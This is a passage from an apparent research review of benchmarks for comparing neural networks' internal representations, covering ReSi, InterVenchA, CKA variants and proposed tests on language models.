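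Researchers in neighbouring areas already correct for the dependence between pairs that share a member. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, analysed 703 pairs of 38 language models. They resampled the 38 models with replacement 2,000 times and recomputed the result from all the pairs each time. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) uses 28 pairs formed from eight people and tests its correlations by shuffling the people's labels. Either method would suit ReSi, although having only ten networks would leave a lot of uncertainty.

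A benchmark should also report results task by task. An overall rank weights each question by the number of tests the designers happened to write for it. It would also hide differences between domains, such as CKA's uneven ranks in ReSi.

Finally, users want to apply a ranking to networks outside the benchmark. The scores that Klabunde and colleagues published allow a rough check of how well rankings transfer. Across the 24 measures, the rank correlation between scores for BERT and scores for ResNet18 is −0.33 on the random-label test and 0.33 on the augmentation test. With only 24 measures, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so success on one network poorly predicted success on the other. Transfer can fail even within one architecture, as it did between the two SmolLM2 datasets in *From Layers to Networks*.

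The table compares four existing tests against these requirements: the accuracy tests of Ding and colleagues, ReSi, the model families of Wu and colleagues, and the vowel study.

| Requirement | Accuracy tests | ReSi | Model families | Vowel study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent answer | Yes | Mostly | Partly | For vowels, not for models |
| Both kinds of error | Yes | In one score | In one score | No |
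| Chance levels of the measures | No | No | Partly | Untrained controls |
| Exact variant and preparation | Stated | Stated, partly varied | Stated | Stated and varied |
| Varied inputs | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty across models | Partly | No | No | Across languages only |
| Results by task | Yes | Yes, plus overall ranks | Yes | One task |
| Transfer to new models or domains | Partly tested | Tested, often fails | Similar pattern in brain scans | One check on pictures |

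Researchers could fill some of these gaps without training new networks. ReSi's networks are public, so researchers could use them to add calibrated scores and better estimates of uncertainty.

### Testing by intervention

Most of these tests measure networks without changing them, so they can't show which information a network relies on. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterVenchA, a benchmark that includes interventions. It concerns sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

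InterVenchA distinguishes two ways networks can share concepts. Translation means that features found in one network can reconstruct the other's activity. Consistency means that the same input activates the same features in both. The benchmark scores them separately, partly by testing whether interventions on features found in one network transfer to the other.

| What the autoencoders learned to do, besides reconstruct each network | Translation | Consistency |
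|---|---|---|
| Translate | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Use consistent features | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

One property therefore did not guarantee the other, and a single score could have hidden this. If the autoencoders are linear, the distinction disappears because both goals lead to the directions that CCA finds.

Dhimoila and colleagues also checked their alignment score against human judgement. People saw the pictures that most strongly activated a feature in one network, then chose which of two sets of pictures belonged to the matching feature in the other. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high scores as for features with low ones.

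InterVenchA ranks methods for finding shared features and does not test CKA, Procrustes or similar measures. It also relies on indirect evidence in real networks, where the true features are unknown, and the method that did best overall was introduced alongside the benchmark. Still, researchers could use it to test similarity measures by checking whether the measures give higher scores to pairs of networks whose features transfer well. The result would depend partly on how well the autoencoders had found the features.

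### Current language models

None of the four tests in the table covers current large language models. The closest is SmolLM2, a small model included in ReSi. Outsiders generally can't see the internal activity of proprietary models, so Tieman and Markou compared models by how well their outputs compress together.

Some 2026 studies use larger or newer models, but they study the models rather than the measures. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates CKA between language models to how the models behave when they interact, and finds a positive association on four collections of text. Four variants of CKA give almost identical results, with coefficients from 0.125 to 0.132 on Wikipedia text, for example. This suggests that the finding does not depend on the variant, but it gives no reason to prefer CKA to a measure from another family.

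Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, on sentences altered in controlled ways. Changes to logical scope, such as what a "not" applies to, reduced RSA scores far more than changes to syntax, to who did what to whom, or to the structure of a discourse. A test of measures could pair their altered sentences with paraphrases. A good measure's score should change a lot for the altered sentences and little for the paraphrases, provided the models' answers to questions about the sentences follow the same pattern.

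Another test could be whether a measure can identify which language models are related, since developers often publish which base model they started from. Tang and colleagues found a case, involving Qwen3-1.7b, where debiased CKA would fail such a test. A benchmark could run many measures on many families of related models. It would also have to record how much each round of retraining changed the model's behaviour, because a heavily retrained model may really have become unlike its ancestor.
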